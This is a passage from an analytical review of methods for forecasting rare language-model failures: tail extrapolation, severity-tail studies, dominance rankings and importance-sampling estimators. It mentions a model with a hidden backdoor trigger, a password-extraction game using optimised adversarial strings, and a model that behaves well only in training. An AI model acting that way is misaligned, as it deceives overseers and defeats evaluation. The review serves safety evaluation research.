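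The forecast was too low for all eleven models. The worst prompt in deployment was 5 to 246 times as likely as forecast to produce an offensive first word, with the lowest factor for Gemma 3 1B and the highest for Gemma 3 27B. The error did not consistently grow or shrink with model size. The factor was 55 for the smallest Gemma model, and among the Qwen models it ranged from 8 for the smallest to 46 for the next smallest.

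These figures come from a harsh test. Each is the median over 200 random draws at the deployment size that gave that model its worst result. The forecasts also used only 44 prompts, fewer than half as many as the smallest test by Jones and colleagues. The ten highest scores are more than a fifth of the 44, so they barely count as a tail.

Other results from the same dataset show that forecasts can be too low or too high. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the offensive-word score for the smallest Qwen model on a larger set of toxic or flagged prompts, then forecast results for deployments ten times as large as the test. The average forecast was too low from 1,000 prompts, nearly right from 5,000 and too high from 25,000. For three other scores, including reply length and a classifier's toxicity rating, forecasts from 5,000 prompts were also too high on average. Schwarzer and Niekum think some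 of these scores level off near an upper limit, while the straight line keeps rising.

### Noise, curvature and missing kinds of input

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error of a straight-line forecast into three main parts, one of which is noise from the random choice of test queries. The method assumes that about 1 query in 1,000 reaches the highest of 1,000 scores, but such a high score is often rarer than that. Its true frequency, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is about 1 in 1,780. The method therefore treats high scores as more common than they are, which makes the line rise too fast.

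Noise makes the forecast too high on average for every model whose tail is exactly straight. When the deployment is 100 times as large as the test, the average forecast equals the expected worst score in a deployment 4.6 times as large as the actual one. This is probably much of the reason Jones and colleagues' forecasts of worst-query risk were too low only 34% of the time. For models G and H, the average forecast from 1,000 queries would correspond to about 5.9% and 0.11%, instead of 1.7% and 0.03%. Both are about 3.5 times too high, so the ratio between them stays close to 50.

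An individual forecast can be much further off than the average. With 44 test prompts and 891 deployment prompts, the typical error on a perfectly straight tail is equivalent to misjudging the deployment's size by a factor of about 25. Schwarzer and Niekum's corrections remove the bias, but much of the random variation remains. Even the best method of this general kind, using only the ten highest scores, would typically be wrong by a factor of nearly 10.

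Curvature depends on the model and its inputs, and it can make the forecast too high or too low. If the tail is lighter than an exponential, the line rises too fast. For a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, one value in 100 exceeds 2.33 and one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09. Extending a line through these points gives 4.62 for one in 100,000, but the true value is 4.26. If the tail is heavier than an exponential, the line rises too slowly. For a power law with an exponent of 3 and a minimum of 1, the same calculation gives about 21, but the true value is 46.

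The remaining part comes from kinds of input that the test happens to miss. Suppose that a share ε of queries belongs to a rare, risky kind. The probability that a test of m queries contains none of them but a deployment of n queries contains at least one is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n]

Model D's hidden trigger appears in one input in 100,000, so there is about a 99% chance that a test of 1,000 queries misses it and a deployment of a million queries includes it. When the test misses it, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the line fitted to them describes only how the risk of ordinary queries grows. Jones and colleagues compare their method to predicting the temperature deep in a lake from measurements near the surface. That prediction would fail in the same way if a separate cold current ran below the deepest measurement.

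A generalized Pareto distribution can curve, so it may reduce the error from fitting a straight line, but it doesn't solve this problem because it uses the same test scores. If the test doesn't contain the trigger, D's scores are identical to those of model C, which has no trigger, so any method that uses only these scores must make the same forecast for both. A forecaster can avoid underestimating D by always assuming the worst, but then every model would look equally dangerous.

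If forecasts of failure rates for earlier models were ten times too low on average, a tester can multiply the next forecast by ten. This removes the average error, but the tester still can't tell which of two models with the same test scores has a hidden problem.

### Training a model to be forecastable

No forecaster can recover information missing from the test, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, measure the error, and adjust the model to reduce it.

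Adjusting a model to make its failures easier to forecast can make it fail more often, because a model that fails all the time is easy to forecast. In an early version of one experiment, the average squared error of the forecasts fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block any part of an adjustment that would raise an input's risk score. This doesn't guarantee that every score falls, since an adjustment made for one input also affects others.

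That experiment was a password game in which the system prompt gave a small Qwen model a secret password and told the model never to reveal it. Each user prompt was an attempt to extract the password. About 0.3% of the prompts contained strings of characters that a search program had optimised to break the original model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these strings, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one.

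The forecast for new passwords typically missed by a factor of about 57 before training and about 1.8 after, a roughly 60-fold reduction in squared error. Training the model directly to keep the password, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced the squared error less than sixfold.

Both forms of training also made the highest probability of a leak about 40 orders of magnitude smaller. At that level, the forecast's accuracy makes little practical difference, since nobody will send enough prompts to see a leak. The result shows that training can change the shape of a tail, but direct safety training had already dealt with the danger.

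A gentler version of the method is more relevant to models that still have some risk. It lets scores return towards their original values after they have fallen, and it discourages the model from making forecasts easier by squeezing all its scores together. In a harder version of the password game, the forecasts' squared error fell by a factor of 4.4, and the highest leak probability fell by a factor of about 400. On toxic WildChat prompts, the squared error fell by a factor of 3.2, and forecasts improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. For one set, the forecast was about 60 times too low before training and within a factor of two afterwards, but Schwarzer and Niekum picked this example because its original error was large.

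In Schwarzer and Niekum's first attempt on the toxic prompts, the forecasts improved at every model size, but the models stopped giving usable replies and wrote mostly asterisks. The safeguard against changing the model too much checked the wrong word, so it missed this. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count these runs as evidence for the method. In the later, gentler runs, the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

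The maze experiment gave less reason to prefer the new training. That training reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 14, while training the agent only to get better results reduced it by a factor of 15. After a correction to the forecasts, the new training reduced the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for the other method. The new training also reduced the agent's worst-case losses more.

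Training a model to lower any risk score can also make the score less meaningful. The score in the password game measures only the first word of the reply, so a model could learn to reveal the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger Qwen model. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them after the first word. The forecast-trained model and the one trained directly for safety never leaked it. By the rule of three, this puts their leak rates on these prompts below about 0.04%.

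Schwarzer and Niekum trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the largest model's results in the harder password game varied widely. Its squared error fell by factors of 6, 162 and 224 in three runs that differed only in their random choices. The method also needs large sets of scored inputs during training, so it saves work mainly when a developer will later make many forecasts from small tests.

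More importantly, the large training sets must contain the rare kinds of input. The passwords in the final tests were new, but the types of attack were the same as in training. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the others, the original model's forecasts typically missed by a factor of about 5,000. Training reduced this factor to about 5, but only because the training sets included examples of the attacks that would appear in deployment. The experiments don't show whether training would improve forecasts for a type of attack absent from the training sets.

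## Do equal error rates mean equally serious errors?

Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether open models with similar averages differ in the severity of their worst outputs, though both results are weaker than they first appear. *ERRORQUAKE* graded factual errors by 21 open models and reported many pairs with similar error rates but clearly different severity tails. Zhou compared toxic outputs from four open models and found no difference in tail shape between models with matching averages.

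### A slope from earthquake statistics

*ERRORQUAKE* uses 10,000 factual questions in eight fields, written by a language model. Answers are graded from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5, and more serious errors get higher grades. A wrong middle name gets a 1, the wrong year for a major event a 2, an event credited to the wrong person a 3, and an invented court case a 4. Two language models normally grade each answer. The study averages their grades, or adds a third judge if the two grades differ by more than one point.

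To describe each model's tail, the study borrows a rule about earthquakes. If N(M) is the number of earthquakes of at least magnitude M, then

log₁₀ N(M) = a − bM

The number a depends on how many earthquakes there are in total, and the slope b on how quickly they become rarer with size. If b is 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each whole unit of magnitude. If b is 0.5, they become only about three times rarer, so a larger share of them are big. *ERRORQUAKE* replaces magnitude with the severity grade and estimates b from all errors at or above a cutoff:

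b = 0.434 / (average grade of those errors − cutoff + 0.25)

For example, if the errors graded 2.5 or higher have an average grade of 2.637, b is about 1.12.

The main result is that 85 of the 210 pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but 95% confidence intervals for b that did not overlap. This count uses what the study calls human consensus grades. With the automated judges' grades, the count is 31, about a quarter of the roughly 120 pairs with similar enough error rates by those grades.

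### Slopes with different cutoffs

In the paper's leading example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got about 58.6% of questions wrong, but their slopes differed by 0.47. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lower slope, which should mean that more of its errors are serious.

However, the two slopes describe different parts of the scale. The study set each model's cutoff where the fit was best. In the results for all 10,000 questions, DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff is 0.5, so its slope covers all 5,548 of its errors, most of them mild. Ministral-14B's cutoff is 2.5, and its slope covers only 231 errors.

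The difference of 0.47 matches the judges' grades from an earlier, 4,000-question version of the test. The paper includes enough counts from that version to recalculate both slopes with the same cutoff.

| Cutoff for both models | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| 3.0 | 1.41 | 1.28 |

The slopes are nearly equal with a cutoff of 1.5 or 2. With a cutoff of 2.5 they differ by 0.19, but they are estimated from only 44 and 73 errors, and the standard error of the difference is also about 0.19. Each model made 17 errors graded 3 or higher. If either model was worse, it was Ministral-14B, which made more errors graded 2.5 or higher.

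Most of the other pairs have the same problem. Of the 31 pairs that qualify by the judges' grades, only three have the same cutoff for both models. Nineteen include either DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemma-2-27B, the only two models with a cutoff of 0.5.

Different cutoffs don't explain every difference, though. When all models had the same cutoff, the study still found 22 pairs at a cutoff of 1.5, 38 at 2 and 27 at 2.5. It found only two pairs at 3, because few errors are that serious and the slopes there are too uncertain to separate most models.

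A badly chosen cutoff can also bias b for earthquakes, a problem seismologists know well. In *How to be fooled searching for significant variations of the b-value*, Marzocchi, Spassiani and colleagues (2020) warn that biased estimates can produce apparent variations in b that have no physical cause.

The study's claim about model size also depends on the cutoffs. The study reports that larger models make fewer small slips, but that a higher proportion of their remaining errors are severe. Among 14 dense models, which use all their parameters for every word, the rank correlation between size and b is −0.69 in the 4,000-question version and −0.56 in the 10,000-question version. But if every model has a cutoff of 1.5, the correlation is +0.84. The paper explains this by saying that a low cutoff measures mild errors and a high one measures the tail. But the counts from the 4,000-question version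 also give a positive correlation when the shared cutoff is 2.5 (about +0.7) or 3 (about +0.3). The negative trend appears when five of the smallest models have a cutoff of 3 and two of the largest have a cutoff of 0.5.

The paper sometimes mixes up its two versions. According to one table's caption, the failure rates come from 10,000 questions, but the smallest rate above zero is about 250 in a million, or one answer in 4,000. The paper also gives a p-value of 0.006 for the correlation of −0.56. With 14 models, it should be about 0.04, and 0.006 fits the correlation of −0.69 from the smaller version. The version matters because Phi-3.5-mini's error rate is 28.5% in one and 49.7% in the other, so two models can have similar error rates in one version but not in the other.

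### How reliable are the severity grades?

Three people graded the severity of 519 of the errors to check the measurements. They largely agreed with one another (the reliability of their average grade was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect), and the judges' ranking roughly matched theirs (the correlation was 0.89).

The judges were much less accurate about how many errors were serious. In a pilot with 100 answers, they graded nine answers 3 or higher, and a human expert agreed about only two of them. The study reports that the judges caught every answer the expert considered this serious, but that result is based on only those two answers. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) test this question on image descriptions with deliberate errors.

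The count of 85 pairs relies on human-consensus grades for 186,521 answers, which would take about 3,100 hours to read once at a minute each. The appendix the paper cites for these grades compares results from the automated judges instead. The abstract also presents the slopes of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B as a human-consensus result, but the numbers match the judges' grades. The 31 pairs are therefore easier to check than the 85.

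The slopes also depend on fine distinctions between grades. In the pilot, the human rater could reliably distinguish only six of the nine levels. The study had set a correlation of 0.85 with the original ranking as the standard for stability. When it merged the nine levels into seven, the new ranking of models by b correlated with the original at only 0.43, and merging them into five lowered the correlation to 0.16. Correcting for judges' overly harsh grades gave a correlation of 0.847, just below the standard.

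The ceiling at 4 causes another problem, because the formula for b assumes severity has no upper limit. With a cutoff of 3, only three grades remain. If a model made the same number of errors at each, the true slope would be zero, but the formula would give 0.58.

The study also reports that fabrications make up 39% of errors graded 2 or higher and none of the mildest errors. Part of this pattern follows from the scale itself, because its definitions of grades 3.5 and 4 require a fabrication.

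### Counting the serious errors directly

The slope b describes how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises above the cutoff, but not how many errors there are. In the 10,000-question version, Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-Small-24B were both wrong about 56% of the time, but the judges graded 371 of Gemma's answers 3 or higher and only 41 of Mistral's. Their slopes above a cutoff of 3 are 1.04 and 1.25, with overlapping confidence intervals. Someone who looked only at the error rate and b would miss the ninefold difference in the number of answers graded 3 or higher.

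Across all 21 models, b is almost unrelated to the share of errors graded 3 or higher, with a rank correlation of about +0.12 in the counts from the 4,000-question version. The correlation should be strongly negative, because a lower b should go with a larger share. The study also predicted how many errors of this severity each model would make. Only four of the 21 predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual count, and none was too high. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.44, below the study's target of 0.75.

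Comparing the counts directly gives better evidence. After a correction for multiple comparisons, 58 pairs with similar error rates differed significantly in how many errors the judges graded 3 or higher. This result doesn't rely on b, and it supports the study's broader point that an error rate can hide differences in severity.

The grading may still have exaggerated these differences. The second judge often failed to return a grade, especially for smaller models' answers. In the 4,000-question version, only 95 of Phi-3.5-mini's answers had grades from two judges. Averaging two grades pulls extreme ones towards the middle, so an answer with a single grade is more likely to stay at 3 or above. The five models with the most errors graded 3 or above all had nine billion parameters or fewer, and relatively few of their answers had the half grades that averaging tends to produce. Missing second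 grades may explain part of the ninefold gap between Gemma and Mistral.

### Five checks for a difference in tail shape

Zhou used the tail index instead of b. Four models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo) each completed 30,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public test set. A classifier, Detoxify, then estimated the probability that each completion was toxic. Before the full runs, Zhou wrote down five conditions that any comparison between two models must meet:

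1. Their average toxicity is nearly equal.
2. Their average toxicity within the worst 10% of outputs is also nearly equal.
3. Each model has at least 500 outputs beyond the threshold where the tail starts.
4. A generalized Pareto distribution fits the scores beyond the threshold.
5. The estimated tail index changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentage points in either direction, for example from the top 3% of scores to the top 5% or the top 1%.

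Two models that meet these conditions count as different only if the 95% confidence intervals for their tail indices don't overlap and the indices differ by more than 0.1.

The number of outputs needed beyond the threshold, for each model, is at least

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × (1 + ξ)² / (Δξ)²

Here ξ is the typical tail index and Δξ is the difference to detect. The values z₁ and z₂ come from the Gaussian distribution and depend on the rates of false positives and missed differences the tester will accept. At the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detection and a tail index near zero, the formula becomes 15.7 / (Δξ)². Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570 outputs beyond the threshold. If the tail is the top 5% of scores, that means about 31,400 prompts per model. Detecting half that difference takes four times as many.

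The checks ruled out three results that might have looked like discoveries. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou added random noise to the numbers that represent words inside Qwen2.5-3B. The tail index rose by 0.28, from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fitted distribution passed its test, but only 100 outputs lay beyond the threshold. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

Another false result arose because Detoxify's scores are probabilities, which can't exceed 1. With the threshold at the top 5%, the four models appeared to have very heavy tails, with indices between 0.91 and 1.21, but the generalized Pareto distribution fitted only one of them. At the top 1%, many of Mistral-Nemo's scores were crowded just below 1, and its index fell from 1.21 to −1.01. Zhou then converted each probability s to log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), which have no upper limit. On that scale, the distribution fitted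 all four models at the top 1%, with indices between −0.18 and zero. The log-odds suit the method better, but they don't give a truer picture of the tail.

The last false positive appeared at only one threshold. With the tail defined as the top 3% of log-odds, the indices of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139, and their confidence intervals didn't overlap. The difference didn't pass at any of the other four thresholds. Qwen's index also changed too much when the threshold moved, so the pair failed the fifth check.

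### How strong is Zhou's negative result?

Only Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B were similar enough on both averages for a final comparison. Their tail indices differed by 0.095, just below the required 0.1, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Zhou concludes that the study found no difference of the required size in this one pair, but does not claim that none exists.

Even if the true difference had been 0.1, the study could easily have missed it. In Zhou's simulations with about 1,500 outputs beyond the threshold, as Zhou had originally planned, the rules detected a difference of that size only about 46% of the time.

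The final comparison used far fewer outputs. Zhou moved the threshold from the top 5% to the top 1% after seeing the data, because the distribution fit all four models only at 1%. The top 1% of 30,000 outputs is 300, fewer than the 500 that the third check requires. With 300 outputs, each index has a margin of error of about 0.11, so the two confidence intervals separate only if the estimates differ by about 0.23. If the true difference were 0.1, the intervals would separate about 6% of the time. The fifth check can't work fully at this threshold either, because raising the threshold by two percentage points would leave no outputs.

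Zhou points out that no pair passed every check at any of the five thresholds, so the late change did not cause the negative result. This eases concern about false positives, but it doesn't make the test better at detecting a real difference.

Zhou also scored the same outputs by how improbable their wording was under another language model. The generalized Pareto distribution didn't fit any model's scores, so Zhou took the comparison no further. The highest-scoring outputs were things like computer code and website boilerplate, rather than more extreme versions of ordinary text. Results from two scoring methods and one set of prompts can't rule out differences in the tails of other harms, such as the factual errors studied in *ERRORQUAKE*.

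Tail shape can matter even when two models have produced equally bad outputs so far, because training may search for extremes. Developers often train a language model to get high scores from a reward model, which predicts how people would rate the language model's answers. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, the language model can score arbitrarily high without becoming more useful, even while staying close to its original behaviour. The scores of the two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous.

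### Averaging the worst outputs

A tester can use tail value at risk, also called conditional value at risk, to compare serious failures without estimating the shape of a tail. It is the average severity of the worst X% of outputs, for a fixed X. Zhou's second check uses the worst 10%.

For example, models J and K each answer 100 questions. J makes 40 errors of severity grade 1, while K makes 10 errors of grade 4, and all their other answers are correct. Both have an average severity of 0.4. But the average severity of the worst 10% of answers is 1 for J and 4 for K.

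The result depends on the chosen fraction. Suppose one model's ten worst answers all have grade 2, while another's are split evenly between grades 1 and 3. Both models have a tail value at risk of 2 over their worst ten answers, but over their worst five, the first model's is still 2 and the second's is 3.

Stochastic dominance compares models without relying on a single threshold or fraction. One model dominates another to first order if it exceeds every severity threshold no more often than the other does. J doesn't dominate K in this sense, because it makes more errors above grade 0. Second-order dominance compares tail value at risk for every fraction, from the worst outputs to all of them. J does dominate K to second order, because the average severity of its worst outputs is never higher than K's at any fraction and is often lower. Anyone who dislikes risk should therefore prefer J,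 however strong that dislike is.

Many pairs of models have no clear winner, because one is better for some fractions and the other for the rest. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) therefore ranked models by how far each pair departs from full dominance. It compared 12 models on 5,000 instructions and combined eight automatic measures of quality into one score per output.

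Mean win rate, a common way to rank models, counts how many rivals a model beats, but not by how much. Flan-T5, a Google model, ranked fifth or sixth by mean win rate, depending on how the researchers combined the measures, but last by second-order dominance. When ChatGPT graded the outputs instead, Flan-T5 ranked eleventh by the same method, which supports the lower ranking.

With the combined score, Flan-T5 ranked sixth by mean win rate, eleventh by first-order dominance and twelfth by second-order dominance. Most of this drop therefore had little to do with the extra weight second-order dominance gives to the worst outputs. Much of it came from comparing whole distributions instead of counting wins. The example also doesn't show two models with equal average scores and different tails, because a mean win rate is not an average score.

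In Nitsure and colleagues' toxicity tests, the two kinds of dominance ranked five models identically on a combined set of 20,000 toxic and harmless prompts. The ranking depended more on which text the classifier scored. On the toxic prompts, MPT-30B was the least toxic of the five when the classifier scored only the model's output, but fourth least toxic when the prompt was included.

Tail value at risk and second-order dominance reflect both how many bad outputs a model produces and how bad they are. Neither requires a tail index or a fitted distribution, so they avoid the errors Zhou found in estimates of tail shape. They still depend on the judge's grades, and they can't be used to predict outputs worse than those in the test.

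Averages over the worst cases can also overlook very rare failures. *SHARP* (2026) compares models' safety mainly by their average risk on the worst 5% of prompts. On *ERRORQUAKE*'s scale, a grade 4 failure occurring once in a million outputs would raise the average within the worst 5% by at most 0.00008. Looking only at the worst millionth of outputs would make such a failure obvious, but even in a test of ten million outputs, that fraction would contain only ten.

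## How is a failure too rare to sample given a probability?

If a test of a million queries finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is the same for a model that fails once in a hundred million queries as for one that fails once in a trillion. Telling the two apart requires information other than a count of failures.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), a paper from the Alignment Research Center, defines this task as low-probability estimation. Given a model, a precisely specified input distribution and a yes-or-no test of the output, the tester must estimate the probability of a yes that is too rare to measure by random sampling. Ideally, the method would work even if nobody had found an input that causes the failure.

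Knowing how a system works can sometimes make it possible to estimate the probability of a failure without seeing an example of it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a random-looking 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces one particular code is computationally infeasible, but the probability that a random input produces it is easy to estimate at about one in 2^256, because the codes behave like random numbers.

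Wu and Hilton are most concerned about a model that looks for signs of whether it is in training or in use, and behaves well only in training. The inputs that reveal this behaviour might be very hard to find. Wu and Hilton suggest testing such a model on a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input at least a tiny probability.

### Searching for inputs or extrapolating from activations

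Wu and Hilton tried four methods on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, each of which draws every token (a word or piece of a word) independently. In one distribution, the words "He screamed" or "She screamed" come before random capital letters and punctuation. They estimated the probability of a harmless event, in which the model's first choice for the next token is one particular token out of about 48,000.

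The tokens chosen as targets had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times. In that many runs on random inputs, the model would produce even the most common target less than once on average.

Two of the methods use importance sampling to draw inputs that are more likely to produce the target. The token-by-token method treats each position separately and makes a token more common there if it tends to raise the target's score. The random-walk method changes one token at a time and favours inputs on which the target scores highly. It can therefore find combinations of tokens, such as when the target scores highly only if the last two tokens match.

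The other two methods extrapolate from activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, instead of searching for inputs that produce the target. The simpler one fits a roughly Gaussian curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs.

Suppose a failure requires two independent features of the activations, each present in one input in 1,000. Among 5,000 random inputs, about five have the first feature and five have the second, but probably none has both. Recombination splits each input's activations into two parts, one for each feature, and pairs every first part with every second part. About 25 of the resulting 25 million combinations have both features, so the estimated probability of failure is one in a million, even though no input caused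 a failure. If the features instead never occurred together, the true probability would be zero, but the estimate would still be one in a million.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates. On the four-layer model, the random-walk method was typically off by a factor of 5.3, the token-by-token method by 7.5, recombination by 9.3 and the Gaussian method by 12. On the smallest model, the token-by-token method did slightly better than the random-walk method. These factors are calculated from the published squared errors of the logarithms. Guessing the same probability for every target on the four-layer model would have been off by a factor of 14, so even the best method was imprecise.

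The recombination method's estimates improved with many more samples, but levelled off before they became as accurate as those from importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that assuming independence limits the method's accuracy.

They remain interested in activation methods because developers could use them to train a model to lower its estimated failure probability without finding an input that causes the failure. This kind of training is possible if the estimate changes smoothly with the model's parameters. With importance sampling, it amounts to finding inputs that cause the failure and training on them, which developers already do and call adversarial training. However, training with an activation method might also exploit errors in the estimate, so a lower estimate would not prove that the failure had become rarer.

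### A new evaluation reverses the ranking

Importance sampling often gives an estimate of exactly zero because the search finds no input that produces the target. The penalty Wu and Hilton used for errors is undefined at zero, so before scoring they passed each method's estimates through a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other targets, which turned the zeros into small positive numbers. A tester facing an unknown failure can't fit this curve, because the true probabilities are what they are trying to find.

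*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeated the comparison in July 2026 without this adjustment. Its penalty stays finite when the estimate is zero, and the evaluator can choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. The study also corrected an error in the published code for recombination, which improved that method's results.

The study added its own method, called splitting, which also works on activations. It starts with 2,000 sets of activations and keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target. It copies these until there are 2,000 again, moves each one at random without letting it fall below the cutoff for that 40%, and repeats the process until the activations produce the target. The estimated probability is the product of the shares kept in each round. Twenty rounds at 40% give a probability of about one in 91 million.

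The next table compares results for the four-layer model. The first column gives the typical error with the original adjustment, and the other two give average penalties without it.

| Method | Typical error, adjusted | Equal penalty for high and low estimates | Heavier penalty for low estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk importance sampling | 5.3 times | 380 | 279,000 |
| Token-by-token importance sampling | 7.5 times | 707 | 538,000 |
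| Recombination | 9.3 times | 47 | 857 |
| Splitting | Not tested | 28 | 4,547 |

The original ranking did not hold. The two importance-sampling methods had the worst average penalties on all three models. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, splitting did best on two models and nearly tied with recombination on the third. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, recombination did best on all three, because its errors are mostly overestimates.

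Much of the reversal depends on how heavily an estimate of zero is penalized. For a target with a probability of one in ten million, the equal-penalty formula gives about 3 points for an estimate ten times too low and about 330 for an estimate of zero. The second number depends on a small constant that the evaluator picks to keep the penalty finite. Making that constant 100 times larger would cut the penalty for a zero to about 30. Across the wide range of constants the study tested, the order of splitting and recombination was mostly stable, but the position of the importance-sampling methods changed at the largest values.

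A tester can see when a search has found nothing, so they don't have to report a probability of zero. The two evaluations are compatible if importance sampling gives useful estimates when it finds the target and no estimate when it doesn't. It is more likely to miss the rarest failures, for which the tester most needs an estimate.

Splitting's lead also has qualifications. It took about seven minutes per target on the two-layer model, compared with one or two minutes for importance sampling and about a second for recombination. On the two larger models, recombination beat splitting for targets more common than about one in two million. For the rarest targets, the true probabilities are uncertain, because an event with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples.

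Splitting assumes a shape for the distribution of activations, including its tails, though it doesn't assume that parts of different activations can be recombined. In a small check with 12 targets from the hardest input distribution, the study's usual heavy-tailed assumption gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 8% of the targets, compared with 92% under a Gaussian assumption. The search can also reach activations that no real input would produce.

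All of these methods need access to the model's internals. Importance sampling also needs the exact probability of every input it draws, while the activation methods work only for events that can be recognised from a single set of activations. The checks against 4.3 billion samples are unusually thorough, but they cover only tiny models and single tokens.

Neither study ranked models by their failure rates, and the errors are probably too large to rank two similar models. In repeated runs of splitting, the spread of errors between targets ranged from a factor of about 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and input distribution. For recombination, it ranged from a factor of about 4 to 60. Repeating a method barely changed its estimate for a given target, so averaging several runs would not help much. Either method could easily misrank two models whose failure rates differ by a factor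 of ten.

Researchers have also tried to calculate such probabilities without running the network on any samples. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Wilson Wu and colleagues did this in 2026 for wide networks with random, untrained parameters, and sometimes beat random sampling, including on rare events. Their calculations don't cover the structure that a network gains through training.

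### Reweighting responses from a less safe variant

Harmful behaviour usually spans a whole response, and a model may answer the same request differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* therefore takes one request at a time and estimates the probability that it elicits a harmful response. The paper sent each request to the original model 10,000 times. It also generated 1,000 responses with a less safe variant of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and used importance sampling to estimate the original model's failure rate from them.

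Each response gets a weight equal to the probability that the original model would write that exact text, divided by the probability that the variant would. Suppose that the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the variant does so half the time. In 500 responses, the original would produce 0.05 harmful answers on average, but the variant produces about 250. If their average weight is 0.0002, the estimate is

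250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001

which is the right answer. The weights can vary a great deal, though. If the sample happens to include one harmful answer that both models are equally likely to write, its weight is 1. That answer alone adds 1/500, or 0.002, to the estimate, which is 20 times the true rate. The variant must therefore fail often while still writing the kind of harmful answers that the original would write. The researchers used the cross-entropy method to choose its settings.

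The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples per request, across the 313 harmful requests and five models from the repeated-sampling experiment. The researchers report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also measured how often models agreed excessively with the user and how often they made up facts, using 20 ordinary but leading questions for each behaviour. The reduction in samples was larger for rarer behaviours.

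The comparison leaves out every request that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 direct samples, which is about 73% of the requests for Phi-4 and about 82% for Olmo-3-7B. Leaving them out can also distort the comparison for the requests that remain. A request with a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer on each attempt has about a 10% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 attempts. If it does, direct sampling puts its probability at one in 10,000 or more, which is at least ten times too high.

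Direct sampling therefore can't confirm the method's smallest estimates. The estimate for Phi-4 was about one in 200 billion on a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. The estimate of one in eight million for Llama-3.1-8B on the xenophobia question is also far too small to check with 10,000 samples. The method found very little probability of harm in these cases, but the true probability could be higher if the original model fails in a way that the variant rarely does.

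The researchers also tested forecasts for unseen queries. They estimated the elicitation probabilities of 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and used these to predict the highest probabilities among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the researchers split the rewordings at random. Each original request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every request must have had some in both groups. The result therefore applies to new wordings of known requests, which are easier to predict than new kinds of request.

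This method needs the model's weights to make the variant and to calculate the probability of each response. It assumes that the variant can produce every harmful response the original can, and that the judge recognises each one.

The method can rank two models if each has a suitable variant and both receive the same requests. Its agreement with direct sampling suggests that it would detect a large difference between failure rates of around one in 1,000. Errors in the smallest estimates hardly affect a model's average failure rate, which depends mostly on the riskiest requests. These errors matter more when forecasting how many requests would produce at least one failure if someone tried each a million times. The researchers ranked the five models by direct sampling and did not report whether the variant-based estimates would have given the same order.

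### Following a path between two models

Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe variant of a model, but they study mixtures of the variant and the original. Their 2026 post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, calls this method logit path extrapolation. Logits are the scores that a model gives to every possible next token. At each step of a response, the method mixes the two models' logits in fixed proportions and draws the next token from the mixture.

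Let α be the original model's share of the mixture, so that α = 0 is the variant and α = 1 is the original. As α rises, the mixed model complies with harmful requests less often. Pernice and Aranguri found that, once compliance is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly linearly with α. They measured compliance at values of α where it was still common enough to see, fitted a line and extended it to α = 1.

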